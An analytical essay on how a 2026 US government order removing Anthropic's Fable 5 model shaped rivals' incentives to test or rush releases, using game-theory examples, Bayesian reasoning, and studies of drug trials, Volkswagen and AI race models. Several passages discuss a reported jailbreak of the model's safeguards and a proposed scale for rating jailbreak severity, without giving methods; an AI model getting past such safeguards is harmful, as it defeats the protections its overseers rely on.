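Many commentators expected the removal to have a slower and larger effect on how customers choose suppliers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until Washington explained how it would judge frontier models (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected the order to help Chinese open models spread and encourage countries in the Middle East and elsewhere to build their own. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared Washington might cut them off, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026).

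Customers can protect themselves against another removal by paying a second supplier or keeping a copy of an open-weight model. A government order cannot delete a copy that a company already runs on its own machines, although that copy may be less capable than the best closed models. Demand for both options can outlast the removal, so a rival could spend another month on testing and still compete for these customers. Fear of another removal may therefore let a rival win more customers without adding much to what it loses by delaying its release.

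American businesses showed little sign of a sudden change by August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share of AI-buying businesses using platforms that offer many models, including open ones, rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. The monthly pace was almost the same before and after the removal. In June, 93.2% of the businesses on these platforms also paid Anthropic, so they were mostly adding suppliers instead of replacing one.

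In Slash's data, by contrast, among software companies and startups that spent meaningful amounts on OpenAI or Anthropic, the share using both fell from 26.8% in June to 15.4% in July. Some may have tried a second supplier while Fable 5 was unavailable and dropped it afterwards, though the sample is too erratic to be sure.

Open models have spread much faster on OpenRouter, but that began before the shutdown. Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of its usage in March to more than half by the summer, according to Asplund in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, and Chinese companies already had the four most-used models in the week before Gordon wrote. Low prices are probably a large part of the reason. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 for a million tokens of output, against $50 for Fable 5. But fear of being cut off was strongest outside the United States, and Ramp's figures cover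 only American businesses, so they would not show a French ministry or a Korean bank changing supplier.

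## What the removal tells rivals about their own risk

When a leader's product disappears, its customers look for a substitute, which helps rivals. But both customers and rivals may suspect that the substitutes have the same problem. This second effect is a spillover, meaning harm that one company's failure does to others through lost trust, stricter rules or fear of a shared fault.

Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the cause also applies to rivals. If the leader's data centre floods, a rival with its own data centres gains customers and learns nothing about its own model. If a regulator has decided that models above a certain ability are too dangerous to sell, the rival may gain customers but have to turn them away two months later because its own model is banned too.

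In the single-company calculation, a rival's expected loss from failure had to rise by 75% to cancel the effect of an indefinite removal on its testing, but by only about 8% for a three-week absence. So the rival needs to estimate how much the removal should raise its own expected loss.

### How far a removal should change a rival's beliefs

Suppose a rival gives a 30% chance to the idea that the government will act against any model this capable. If the idea is true, there is a 50% chance that the government will remove the leader's model. If it is false, there is still a 5% chance that the model will disappear for some other reason. The model then disappears. By Bayes' theorem, the rival's new belief is

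(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.81

Out of 100 hypothetical cases, the model is removed in 15 where the idea is true and 3.5 where it is false. The idea is therefore true in 15 of the 18.5 removals, or 81%.

If the cause is an outage or a quarrel with one company, the removal is equally likely whether or not the idea is true, so the rival's belief stays at 30%.

The rival often doesn't know why the model was removed. Suppose it thinks a quarrel between the government and the leading developer had a 20% chance of causing the removal on its own, whatever the government's general policy. The removal then had a 60% chance if the rival's idea about that policy is true and a 24% chance if it is false, so the rival's belief in the idea rises only from about 30% to 52%.

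The last column of the table assumes the rival has no dispute with the government and otherwise faces the same odds as the leader did.

| What the rival thinks caused the removal | Belief that the government will act against any model this capable | Chance that the government removes the rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| No removal yet | 30% | 18.5% |
| Probably a general policy | 81% | 41% |
| Either a general policy or a quarrel | 52% | 28% |
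| An outage, or certainly a quarrel | 30% | 18.5% |

If the rival fears no failure except a government removal, its expected loss more than doubles in the second row, which is enough to outweigh even an indefinite opening. In the third row it rises by 53%, which is enough to lengthen testing during a short absence but not during an indefinite one.

This reasoning also assumes that testing makes a removal less likely. If the government will act against any model this capable, however well tested, another month of red-teaming does little to prevent a removal. The rival would do better to talk to officials before launch, or to release the model only to customers the government accepts. A company that fears a removal may therefore delay its release without doing any more testing.

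### Competing explanations of the June order

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was hard for rivals to interpret, because the two sides soon disagreed about what had happened.

An administration official said the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. They spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which summarises Politico's reporting. David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, said Amodei refused and the administration then issued the order reluctantly. Sacks had often clashed with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). A senior official said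 the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

It is unclear how long Anthropic had to respond. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* cites sources who said the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. That could have been a final deadline after a day of talks, but Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, says officials raised no objection until that Friday.

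Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and apparently the only outside expert to have read the original report, agreed that it should never have led to export controls. She and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop. Officials still maintained that the method gave access to dangerous hacking abilities (Fortune (2026)).

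The officials could reasonably argue that a gap in the safeguards could matter even if nobody had yet obtained anything dangerous through it, because Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. Mowshowitz replied that the government could easily have tested this by checking whether people who used the gap achieved more than people using weaker models. Anthropic reported that researchers at the government's own AI testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This makes the technical case for the order look weak, though the account of the researchers' view comes from the company that the order had shut down.

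Others thought politics had more to do with it. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier. Senator Mark Warner said the administration's motives were open to "serious questions" because of its open hostility to the company. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, blamed both sides. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thought officials regarded Anthropic as an enemy and took the release of Fable 5 as a move against them. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

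*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later traced this to a brief incident some weeks earlier, so this explanation for the removal is probably the least useful to a rival.

### What OpenAI and Google could infer

If one gap in the safeguards was enough to cause the removal, OpenAI and Google had good reason to worry. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and the government still issued the order, so two more weeks of the same work would have protected a rival only slightly. The government left GPT-5.5 on sale, but that gave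 little reassurance to a company preparing a model closer to Mythos 5 in ability.

If Anthropic's response mattered more, rivals could protect themselves more easily by deciding in advance who would answer a call from the White House, and by being ready to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Mowshowitz thought the technical complaint was absurd but still believed Anthropic should have done this. A rival that complied would lose sales while its model was offline, though perhaps for less time. A shorter outage lowers the cost of a failure, and so shortens the best testing time. A company that gets on well with officials may therefore release a model sooner, even though the model is no safer.

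On Anthropic's account, officials had misread a minor finding, and they could just as easily misread one about a model from OpenAI or Google. Further testing would offer little protection against that. Agreement on how to judge the results might help more, and by 30 June Anthropic was drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale has four criteria:

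- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily someone could find it

Google's participation suggests that it saw some risk to itself, but it also had a commercial reason to help because it sold Claude through its cloud service.

If the order came mainly from a quarrel, OpenAI and Google could compete for Anthropic's customers without worrying much more about their own models. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, noted reports that the government planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Even so, both companies had learned how quickly the government could take a product off the market. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) draws this lesson for all American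 developers, and CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order turned voluntary government review into required oversight. When officials have that much discretion and no published standard, companies have a reason to compete for their favour, and the policy analyst Neil Chilson compared this kind of approval process to a beauty contest.

The government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, made while Fable 5 was still offline, is hard to explain by a quarrel with Anthropic. If a rival held the 52% belief in the table and thought such a request four times as likely under a general policy as without one, its belief would rise to 81%, the same as if it had never suspected a quarrel. By late June, the quarrel was probably only part of the explanation, and the request gave OpenAI better evidence of its own risk than the removal had.

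### Drug developers and their competitors' failures

Companies in other industries do respond to their rivals' failures, and the responses of pharmaceutical companies are unusually well recorded. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 drug projects between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease and had reached phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

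Krieger measured a company's chance of giving up a drug project in the six months after a competitor abandoned one. He compared it with the chance for projects of the same age, aimed at the same disease, whose companies had not just received such news. He also separated competitors trying to treat the same disease from those whose drugs acted on the same biological target in the same way, which he counts as using the same technology.

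| The competitor's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same technology | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different technology | No significant change |

The first row is the most striking, because these companies had just lost a direct competitor and stood to earn more if their own drug succeeded. The bad news about the technology easily outweighed that advantage. In 2018, for example, after Incyte announced that its cancer drug had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own.

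These effects are large in relative terms, but an average project had only a 1.2% chance of ending in any given quarter, so even a doubling left the great majority running. Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trials, which implies they redirected over $2 billion of investment.

Krieger found no rise in abandoned projects before a competitor's announcement, and his results held when he focused on projects less likely to have failed on their own. These findings make it less likely that similar drugs were failing at about the same time for the same reasons, without companies learning from each other, but they don't rule it out.

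Frontier AI companies build models in similar ways and sell them to many of the same customers, so a technical failure at one of them most resembles the first row. A removal for reasons peculiar to the leader is closer to the third row. For cases in that row, Krieger found that companies with few competitors were less likely than usual to give up, presumably because the loss of one company left more of the market to each of the others. Frontier AI companies also have few competitors.

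The stage of a project also mattered. Companies with drugs in phase III, the final and largest trials, did not react to failures in phase II, probably because they already had better evidence of their own. Likewise, an AI company that has tested its model thoroughly has less reason to worry about a technical fault in the leader's model. It can also try the reported attack on its own model, if it can get the details. But it can't learn from its tests what the government intends to do.

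Companies may overlook the failures that could teach them most. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, a study of biotech projects, concludes that firms pay too little attention to less conspicuous failures. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it reorganised its testing after a famous shutdown but ignored less publicised reports of faults in models that stayed on sale.

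### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

Customers often know less than rivals do about what went wrong, so they may blame companies that had nothing to do with it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, used the scandal as a natural experiment to study its effects on other German carmakers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz.

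The study uses difference-in-differences to compare how sales of the other German cars changed after the scandal with how sales changed for carmakers that the scandal should not have affected. It also uses a model of how buyers choose between cars to put a dollar value on the change in their opinions. On average, buyers valued the other German manufacturers' cars at $2,057 less than before, and those manufacturers' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without the spillover.

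Enough buyers seem to have become suspicious of German carmakers in general that the suspicion cost Volkswagen's German rivals far more than an ordinary loss of goodwill would have. Those rivals might have expected to pick up Volkswagen's disappointed customers.

Distrust on that scale would give a rival much less reason to hurry, because the rival would lose fewer sales by waiting. In the single-company example, if distrust reduced all the revenue at stake by 34.6%, the best testing time during an indefinite removal would rise from 4.2 weeks to 5.9.

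In June 2026, some customers were afraid to rely on AI suppliers because they were American. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the order's message to the world as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Ball said the order undermined the government's own programme for selling American AI abroad. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the administration refused. Alex Stamos, the security executive who wrote the open letter, said companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. OpenAI and Google could therefore lose foreign customers even if the government never restricted their models, while a Chinese company such as Zhipu would benefit.

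The effect on OpenAI and Google was probably much smaller than on BMW and Mercedes-Benz. A business can try a second AI model for a few dollars and drop it a week later, so it has less need to judge a supplier by its nationality than a car buyer does. Ramp found that OpenAI's share of American businesses barely changed in June, though these businesses had the least reason to fear an order aimed at foreigners.

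## When several rivals compete for the same customers

In the single-company calculation, the rival had to worry only about the leader. When Fable 5 went offline, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers could all compete for its customers, so each had to guess what the others would do. A company that would rather test for another month may still release now if it expects a competitor to release next week.

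### Two rivals and one opening

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each earn 100 from their existing business. (The numbers are invented again, and money is in millions of dollars.) Each can test its new model quickly, with an expected loss from failure of 50, or thoroughly, with an expected loss of 20. The opening is worth G to whichever company releases first, and they share it equally if they release together. With G = 80, they earn:

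| | B tests quickly | B tests thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| A tests quickly | A 90, B 90 | A 130, B 80 |
| A tests thoroughly | A 80, B 130 | A 120, B 120 |

If rival B tests thoroughly, rival A earns 130 by rushing and 120 by testing thoroughly too. If B rushes, A earns 90 by rushing and 80 by testing thoroughly. A therefore rushes whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same for the same reason. Each earns 90, although each would have earned 120 if both had tested thoroughly.

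With G = 40, both test thoroughly and earn 100. A company that rushed alone would take the whole opening but earn only 90.

Rushing always wins a company an extra half of the opening, because it gets the whole instead of half if the other company is slow, and half instead of nothing if the other company is quick. Rushing also adds 30 to the expected loss, so it is worthwhile when G/2 is greater than 30, which means G must be above 60. If the removal made both companies more afraid of failure and raised their expected losses by half, to 75 for rushing and 30 for testing thoroughly, rushing would add 45 to the expected loss and the threshold would rise to 90. Both companies would then test thoroughly even with an opening of 80.

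Adding a third rival makes it more likely that at least one will rush, but less likely that all of them will. With an opening of 50, two rivals would both test thoroughly. Three rivals would get only about 17 each if they all tested thoroughly, so one of them gains by rushing to take the whole 50. The other two still test thoroughly, because a second rival that rushed would win only 25 and add 30 to its expected loss. All three rush only if the opening is worth more than 90.

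Executives have described a similar problem with the pace of AI development. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

### Releasing just before a competitor

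The companies in this game can choose only quick or thorough testing, but real companies can also release a day before a competitor, which makes it much harder for both to avoid rushing.

Suppose the expected loss from failure is 60 with no testing and falls by 5 with each week of testing until it reaches 20 after eight weeks, where it stays. Suppose also that the opening is worth 30 and that waiting has no other costs. If both companies test for eight weeks, they earn 95 each. But A could release a day before B, take the whole opening and earn almost 110. B would then want to release a day before A, and so on.

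This undercutting stops at two weeks of testing. A company that releases at that point gains 30 from the opening, but its expected loss is 50 instead of 20, so it earns 80. The extra expected loss of 30 cancels the gain, so the other company also earns 80 if it gives up the opening and tests for the full eight weeks.

Economists call this result rent equalisation. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that the threat of preemption equalises rents when two firms are deciding when to adopt a new technology, but does not necessarily do so with more than two. They also found that both firms can adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough.

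In the example, the gain from releasing first would be small enough for both companies to wait the full eight weeks if customers came back to the market every week. Suppose a company earns 4 a week from the opening while it alone serves the leader's customers, and the two companies share those customers once both have released. Releasing a week before the other company then earns an extra 4 but adds 5 to the expected loss.

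How much a removal encourages rivals to release before one another depends on whether customers stay with the first company they move to. On OpenRouter, where switching is easy, a rival that arrives a week late has lost little more than a week's sales. Large companies are much less likely to switch a second time, so competition for them could lead rivals to skip a lot of testing.

*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) found that when more than two companies compete, an intense race among the later entrants can weaken the earlier ones' incentive to enter first, sometimes so much that several enter at the same time. A rival that expects two competitors to release within days of its own launch has less reason to cut its testing short, since it will soon have to share the customers anyway.

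### What happens when scientists race to publish

Scientists who want to publish first face much the same choice. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let their ideas mature before publishing them, without knowing whether a competitor has already had the same idea.

If only the first to publish gets credit, another week's work is worthwhile if it raises the result's value by a larger percentage than the chance that a competitor will publish that week. Suppose a week adds 6%, the leader has a 3% chance of publishing, and another competitor has a 4% chance. The combined chance is about 7%, so the researcher should publish now. If the leader disappears, the chance falls to 4% and another week becomes worthwhile.

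Doubling the prize does not directly change this decision, because it doubles both the gain from another week and what the researcher could lose by waiting. A bigger prize leads to haste only if it attracts more competitors or makes existing ones hurry.

The two-rival game gave a different answer because its cost of failure did not depend on the size of the opening. An AI company probably faces some losses that grow with the opening and some that don't. A model that disappoints its users loses more sales if it has more customers, but a lawsuit over a cyberattack may cost the same however many customers the company has just won. Worryingly, a company facing a large opening should therefore be more tempted to cut short its testing for rare disasters than its testing for ordinary faults.

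Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how competition affects structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data and records the time between data collection and deposit.

Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts known before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams raced each other on about 6% of the less promising proteins, and a race was 3.8 percentage points more likely for the more promising ones. Scientists also finished the structures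 of the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein's results barely changed when they allowed for the size of the protein, which strongly predicts quality. This suggests that quality didn't fall simply because important proteins are harder to work on. They also looked at publicly funded groups that were meant to map as many proteins as possible and cared much less about publishing first. These groups spent slightly longer on the more promising proteins, and the quality of their work fell by much less. Hill and Stein estimate from the difference between these groups and other scientists that competition shortened the work by over four months, or about 20%, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

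They supported this with a survey experiment in several fields. Researchers told to imagine a very competitive project planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical protein. Hill and Stein estimate that this follow-up work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

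The study is good evidence that competition makes skilled people hurry and do worse work. We can't tell from it whether rivals hurry more after a removal, because a promising protein offers a bigger reward and attracts more competitors, whereas a removal increases the reward but takes a competitor away. A short removal can also draw in only companies whose models are already nearly finished, since nobody can build a frontier model from scratch in a few weeks.

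### A race that only one team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

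A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the next team, Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to s − Δ, and that would then be its chance of success. By letting the first team win, it gets s(1 − e). The two are equal when

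s = Δ/e

The first team can therefore be this safe without tempting the second to overtake it. If Δ is larger than e, it can be completely safe.

Removing the most capable team can make this race safer or more dangerous. Suppose e = 1 and the teams' capabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The front-runner leads by 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Without the front-runner, the next team leads by only 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%. If the capabilities are instead 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, removing the front-runner lowers the chance from 90% to 50%.

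Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average danger for three teams. With µ and e both set to 1, the most capable team's departure has these effects:

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster with three teams | After the most capable team leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 67% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 75% | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that having fewer teams usually makes the race safer, but two of the rows do not change because a removal takes away the best team, not a random one. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the second team's lead over the third is on average no larger than the first team's lead over the second was. When teams know only their own capability, each remaining team takes more care because it has fewer competitors, but the eventual winner is less capable, which reduces the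 care it takes. At e = 1, these two effects cancel exactly.

When no team knows any team's capability, each responds only to the number of competitors, so removing one makes the race safer. If there were only two teams, the survivor has nobody to race and can be completely safe.

These results apply only loosely to an ordinary product release. A company that releases second can still sell its model, and probably considers losing some customers far less bad than causing a disaster. With e = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety.

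### Spending a lead on safety

The formula Δ/e expresses a simple version of an argument against removing a careful leader. A company that is several months ahead can pause development to work on safety and still be ahead when it resumes. If a government takes away that lead, the remaining companies are closer together and none can pause without falling behind, so they all speed up.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports part of this argument with a model of two countries. The size of the front-runner's lead determines its chance of winning, and racing while the other country pauses multiplies a country's odds by a fixed factor. If that factor is 4 and the countries are level, racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If the front-runner already has a 95% chance, racing adds less than 4 percentage points for the front-runner and about 12 for the country behind.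 The temptation to race is therefore strongest when competitors are level, and they may well be closer to level once the leader has gone.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of its resources towards speed. The model would be relevant if a long removal sent the leader's staff and chips to several smaller rivals.

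Researchers who are better at making discoveries also let their ideas mature for longer, according to Bobtcheff and colleagues. This makes sense if they have less to fear from slower competitors. Anthropic's six-week training delay is an example of a leading company giving up some time for safety.

But a company with a lead won't necessarily use it for safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when a company interested only in profit would do so. In their model, two companies choose how fast to improve their AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the better AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

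In one example, a company's profits rise by 2 for each unit its own AI improves and fall by 1 for each unit its competitor's AI improves. Safety knowledge advances at half the companies' top speed. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, each improves its AI by an extra half unit per period, so each company's profits grow by an extra 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per period. Both therefore prefer to slow down together if racing carries a risk of disaster above 0.5 per period.

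A company that slows down while its competitor races loses more, because its AI falls behind. That loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a company will slow down alone only if the risk is above 1. If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, the companies may both race or both slow down, and in either case neither has a reason to change on its own.

Fudenberg and Koh then give one company a small lead and set the risk at 0.9. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down until its competitor catches up and both then race, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. It would slow down only if it expected its competitor to slow down too after catching up. When safety knowledge is far behind, the leader races regardless. A lead therefore lets a company pause without falling behind, but a leader interested only in profit will pause only if it also fears disaster enough and has some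 confidence that its competitor will slow down too.

For rivals to hold back, the leader's progress also has to be visible. Fudenberg and Koh show that when risk is intermediate, companies find it harder to hold back if each sees the other's new models only after a delay, because one of them could build a lead in secret. A removal that postponed the leader's next release would lengthen this delay unless outside evaluators could report on what the company was building. Armstrong and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that knowing more about other teams makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other's restraint, so their conclusion is less convincing for companies that watch each other for years.

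### Less need to catch up

Removing a dominant leader could also make its rivals more cautious. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can stop developing but cannot restart, and whose risk of disaster grows the longer they continue. In their model, two competing companies never stop earlier than a lone company would, and they may go considerably further.

A company with a strong competitor has less to lose from a disaster. Suppose a further advance would add 10 a week to its profits, while a disaster would end them all. If competition keeps profits at 100 a week, the advance raises them by 10%. If the competitor disappears and profits rise to 200, the same advance adds only 5%. The company will therefore tolerate less risk of disaster in pursuing the advance once its competitor has gone.

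Experiments with people suggest that being behind encourages risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such experiment, a game in which two players run imaginary AI companies. A safe move costs money and advances a company 1 step, while an unsafe move advances it 1.5 steps but makes a setback more likely. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front wins the prize, or the two share it if they are tied.

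*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often. This suggests that rivals may become more careful when the model they are chasing is removed. But players also responded to what their opponent had just done, so one rival's early release could still lead others to release early. Because the players were not risking a real company, their choices are only weak evidence of what an AI developer's board would do.

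The two arguments make different assumptions about whether rivals can catch the leader. If they can't, they may give up racing, and removing the leader could start them again. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that even a tiny head start can make competitors drop out if they cannot leapfrog the leader. If rivals can still catch up, they may be taking risks to do so, and removing the leader could reduce the pressure to take them.

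Frontier AI companies are usually only a few months apart, so they look more like the rivals that can still catch up. But the calming effect of a removal is strongest when it leaves one company without serious competition. In June 2026, OpenAI and Google still competed with each other and with several Chinese developers.

The 19-day removal was also too short to have much effect on the race to build better models. Even if all of Anthropic's research had stopped for all 19 days, which it did not, the company would have lost only about a fifth of a three-month lead. If rivals had a reason to release sooner that month, it was much more likely the chance to win customers before Fable 5 came back.

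## Rules and promises that limit how fast a rival can release

In June 2026, rivals faced an unfinished government scheme, their own published promises and competition law. No law stopped every company from releasing before a set date, so a rival could try to win the leader's customers by hurrying its release.

### A minimum delay for everyone

In the earlier example, two companies each earn 100 from their existing business and compete for an opening worth 30. Each week of testing, up to the eighth, lowers a company's expected loss from failure by 5. Suppose a regulator sets a minimum testing time.

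| Minimum testing time | What the two companies do | Expected losses from failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | One tests for 2 weeks, the other for 8 | 50 and 20 |
| 4 weeks | One tests for 4 weeks, the other for 8 | 40 and 20 |
| 6 weeks | Both test for 6 weeks | 30 and 30 |
| 8 weeks | Both test for 8 weeks | 20 and 20 |

Under the four-week minimum, a company that released on the same day as its competitor would get half the opening and earn 100 + 15 − 40 = 75. It can earn 80 by giving up the opening and testing for eight weeks, so it waits. Each company would prefer to go first, though, so both may still release at four weeks by mistake. Under the six-week minimum, sharing the opening earns 85. The company that would have tested for eight weeks now stops at six, and the combined expected loss is still 60. Raising the minimum makes the hasty company test for longer but lets the careful one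 test for less time, until the minimum reaches eight weeks.

A 30-day (4.3-week) minimum would have little effect on the rival in the single-company calculation, because that rival tests for 4.2 weeks even during an indefinite removal. If testing yields less and less after the first weeks, as it probably does, the rival would instead release after 2.8 weeks, and the minimum would cut its chance of a serious failure from 12% to just under 10%.

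The effect of a 30-day minimum also depends on when the 30 days begin. If they began with the removal, no rival could release during a 19-day absence. If they began when each company gave its model to the government, a company that had done so three weeks before the removal could release nine days into the absence and might be the only rival to release before it ended. This second rule would lead companies to submit models early, perhaps before finishing them. Neither rule would ensure 30 days of testing, because a company could test for a week and then wait.

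### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order required agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

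So the 30 days are an upper limit on the government's access, and the order sets no minimum for testing. They come before release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Both the draft and the final order ruled out any mandatory licence or permit, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although some members of the administration had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs.

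Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026), so when Fable 5 went offline, a rival couldn't know whether its next model would be covered or whether volunteering for review would protect it from an order like Anthropic's. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release plans, and noted that the voluntary framework could become a basis for stronger oversight. If anything, a company that expected stricter rules by August had a reason to release in June.

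The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. He called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Developers may refuse a review under the order, but within weeks of signing it the government had used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A developer considering refusal would find those actions hard to ignore. In August, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release.

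Conner's description seems fair for the most capable American models, but under an ordinary licensing system applicants would at least know what they had to prove. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the order contains the parts of a workable system but does not make it mandatory.

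A fixed minimum delay discourages companies from rushing because each knows that its competitors have to wait too. A secret, flexible rule discourages rushing much less. If officials might clear one model in five days and hold another for 30, companies will still race, and will put more of their effort into pleasing officials. The framework also gave Zhipu in Beijing no reason to delay GLM-5.2.

### Promises that depend on competitors

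The big developers also publish safety policies that specify the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Several versions have included a clause about competitors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser, saying that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

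Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a clause much like OpenAI's. The company had also promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew Anthropic's ability to control it, but Axios reported that it rolled back that promise in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

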